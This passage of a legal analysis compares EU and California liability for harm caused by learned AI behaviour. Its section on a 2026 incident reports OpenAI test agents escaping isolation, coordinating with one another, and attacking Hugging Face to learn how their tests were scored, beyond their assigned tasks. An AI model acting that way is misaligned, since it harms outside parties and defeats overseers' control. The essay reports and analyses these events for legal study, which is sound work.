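The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would often be hopeless if the developer kept all the evidence to itself. Article 9 therefore lets a court order disclosure once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court can also order the defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that people can understand. For a learned system, a claimant would want the annotators' instructions, the test results and the dated versions of the reward.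 Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

If the defendant doesn't hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. A company that blacked out the important fields in a crash record, as Tesla did in its federal filing about the New Jersey crash, would run a considerable risk of that presumption in a European court. But the rule applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never recorded who labelled its data has no such record to disclose. Recital 46 partly closes this gap by extending the presumption to products without the operating logs that the law requires.

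Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive gives no percentages, but suppose a national court normally expects to be about 90 percent sure and the evidence makes a defect 60 percent probable. The claim would ordinarily fail, but under this rule it could succeed unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. Recital 48 names machine learning as one source of complexity and says the claimant needn't explain how the AI system works.

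An earlier victim's success can also help a claimant. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This should work well for cars that all carry the same frozen weights, but it will be less useful for robots that learn from their owners, since each robot soon differs from the rest.

### Harms the directive leaves out

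Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Several of the harms that philosophers and reporters have discussed fall outside it, even supposing that they happened after 9 December 2026:

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot dog runs into a child | Yes, if the robot is defective | Personal injury |
| A healthy patient becomes clinically depressed after a false cancer diagnosis | Yes, if the system is defective | Medically recognised psychological harm |
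| A lift makes an executive miss a valuable meeting | No | Purely financial loss |
| An admissions program marks down women | No | Discrimination |
| A robot burns down a warehouse | No | Property used only for business |

The victims in the last three rows may have claims under other laws. Discrimination law would help the applicants, for example, and the executive might have a contract to rely on. But the directive's presumptions wouldn't apply to those claims, and a rejected applicant may find it just as hard as an injured patient to prove what a model learned.

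The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered claims based on fault and would have helped some claimants. If a claimant established that a defendant had broken certain duties of care, the court could have presumed that this led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member steering it through the European Parliament, objected.

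Critics of the proposal usually argued that it overlapped with the new product rules and the AI Act. That argument is reasonable for injuries from defective products, but weak for discrimination and purely financial losses, because the product rules don't cover them and the AI Act doesn't entitle anyone to compensation.

### California and the machine that acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule comes from AB 316, a bill that became law in October 2025. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell linked the bill to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

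Companies have tried something like this defence. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline in effect suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

The law firm Baker Botts says AB 316 applies from 1 January 2026 and calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law creates no new right to sue, and the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong. Defendants can still offer evidence that something else caused the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that another person was at fault. The wording is broad enough to cover a company that fine-tunes a model or a customer who uses one. It might also cover an annotator, who helped to develop the system.

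The barred defence differs only slightly from the permitted ones. A manufacturer whose robot dog injured a child can't tell the jury that the robot decided to gallop by itself, but it can say that no reasonable manufacturer would have expected a robot to discover galloping. The second argument is about what the manufacturer could have known, so the claimant can answer it with evidence about other robots, earlier tests and ignored warnings. California has barred a crude version of the argument that the manufacturer lacked control, but it lets the jury consider whether the manufacturer lacked knowledge, the other condition for blame.

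That seems the right place to draw the line, although it may have little practical effect, because a competent lawyer would probably have preferred the second argument anyway. AB 316 is most useful against a company that hopes a jury will blame the AI, as participants in some of the experiments on blame partly did.

Evidence about training may be a little easier to find in California than in many other places. Another state law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. That documentation could help a claimant work out which records to request, even if it can't show why a system gave a particular answer.

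In September 2025, US Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they substantially modified it. The bill would settle whether software on its own is a product, which American courts have disagreed about.

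### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

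Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

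A human contractor who behaved like this would be an obvious defendant. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead put all the responsibility on the company. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It makes these allegations:

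- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task;
- it left out or removed safeguards while training the models and experimenting with them;
- it tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, although it had told the public that it kept strict control;
- in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped from the test environment;
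- it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

If the state can prove these points, it has a strong case that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on an outsider. It wouldn't need to prove that anyone could have predicted hundreds of agents working together.

The words "ignored or missed" cover two faults. An employee who saw the signs and carried on knew about the danger, while a company that missed them didn't know but should have. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", which fits ignoring the signs much better than missing them.

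Bonta said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", and the complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the July attack are evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Those that happened or came to light afterwards matter more to the state's claim that the public is still in danger.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also objected that California had targeted one company for a problem all the leading laboratories had recognised. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, Wells reports.

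Pusateri's second point may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had reason to expect it. The point helps OpenAI more if the laboratories identified the problem only because of the summer's incidents. The timing is unclear from the statement to the press, and OpenAI can make a fuller argument in court.

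What other companies do also matters to the standard of care. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar groups testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI might argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Courts take common practice into account, but they can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

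Nobody outside OpenAI has established what part training played. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact their findings, though they say they noted anything important it removed. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

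California accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without enough safeguards and misleading people about it. Both could be wrong whatever the models had learned and from whom, so the state may not need to settle who is responsible for learned behaviour. It relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that the public shares. It wants court orders and penalties. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

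AB 316 may not matter much in this case. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the People of California, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies. OpenAI also hasn't used the barred defence in its public statements.

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the European Union's directive even if the attack had happened a year later, because it is a company and only individuals can claim. A developer also isn't liable under the directive for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, which would exclude a purely experimental model. Learned behaviour can evidently do harm before a model becomes a product, and victims then have to rely on negligence or other parts of the law.

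### The robot that loads the knives point up

Suppose a company starts selling a home robot in January 2027 that learns household jobs from its owner. The owner spends a month teaching it to load the dishwasher and always puts the knives in point up. The robot does the same. A dinner guest reaches into the dishwasher for a spoon and cuts a tendon. The guest has €20,000 of medical costs and lost wages, and a court values the pain and suffering at €60,000.

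In the EU, the guest would probably sue the manufacturer first. The company would say that the robot did what its owner wanted, and that many sensible people load knives this way. The guest would answer that the company had designed the robot to learn from untrained people, so bad lessons were a foreseeable part of its use, and that a simple rule could have made it turn blades downwards. The guest seems to have the better argument, but if the court decides that people can't expect a robot to be more careful than an ordinary household, there is no defect and the manufacturer owes nothing.

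If the robot is defective, the owner's contribution doesn't reduce the guest's claim. The manufacturer owes the full €80,000, provided national law allows compensation for pain and suffering, and may then try to recover some of it from the owner. As long as the manufacturer can still send updates, it also can't argue that the robot left the factory without the habit.

The owner doesn't become a manufacturer by teaching the robot. The directive treats people who modify a product as manufacturers only if they supply or use it commercially, and the robot's manufacturer presumably foresaw that owners would teach it. The guest could sue the owner under national negligence law, perhaps for failing to mention the knives. A firm that taught robots unusual new jobs and rented them out would be much more likely to count as a manufacturer.

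In California, the guest could sue the company for both negligence and strict liability, since a robot is a product there however the courts classify software. A design is defective there if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it caused the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The second test suits this case because the manufacturer would have to explain what benefit there was in letting the robot copy the habit.

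AB 316 would stop both defendants from blaming the robot's autonomy. The company developed it, and the owner used it and arguably modified it. But each could blame the other. Suppose the jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the company and 30 percent on the owner, with the same damages in dollars. California lets the guest collect all the financial losses from either defendant, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain. The most the company would have to pay is

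$20,000 + 0.7 × $60,000 = $62,000

and the guest would have to get the other $18,000 from the owner. If the owner has neither money nor insurance, the guest does better in Europe.

If the owner is the one who gets cut, a European court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the owner's own fault, and a California jury would reduce it by the owner's share of the fault. If the robot had instead learned by itself to load knives point up because more fit that way, the owner would have done nothing wrong unless they had noticed and ignored it. The manufacturer would then be the only plausible defendant in both places, and in California it would probably answer the negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the robot learned.

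Under paragraph 56 of the Parliament's 2017 resolution, the owner's responsibility would have grown with every week of lessons. In neither legal system does responsibility depend on how long the teaching lasted, but a long period of teaching could still matter as evidence. If the robot had sent recordings of the lessons to the manufacturer, the guest could ask the court to order their disclosure. The recordings would show that the owner had taught the habit and that the manufacturer had been receiving examples of it for a month.
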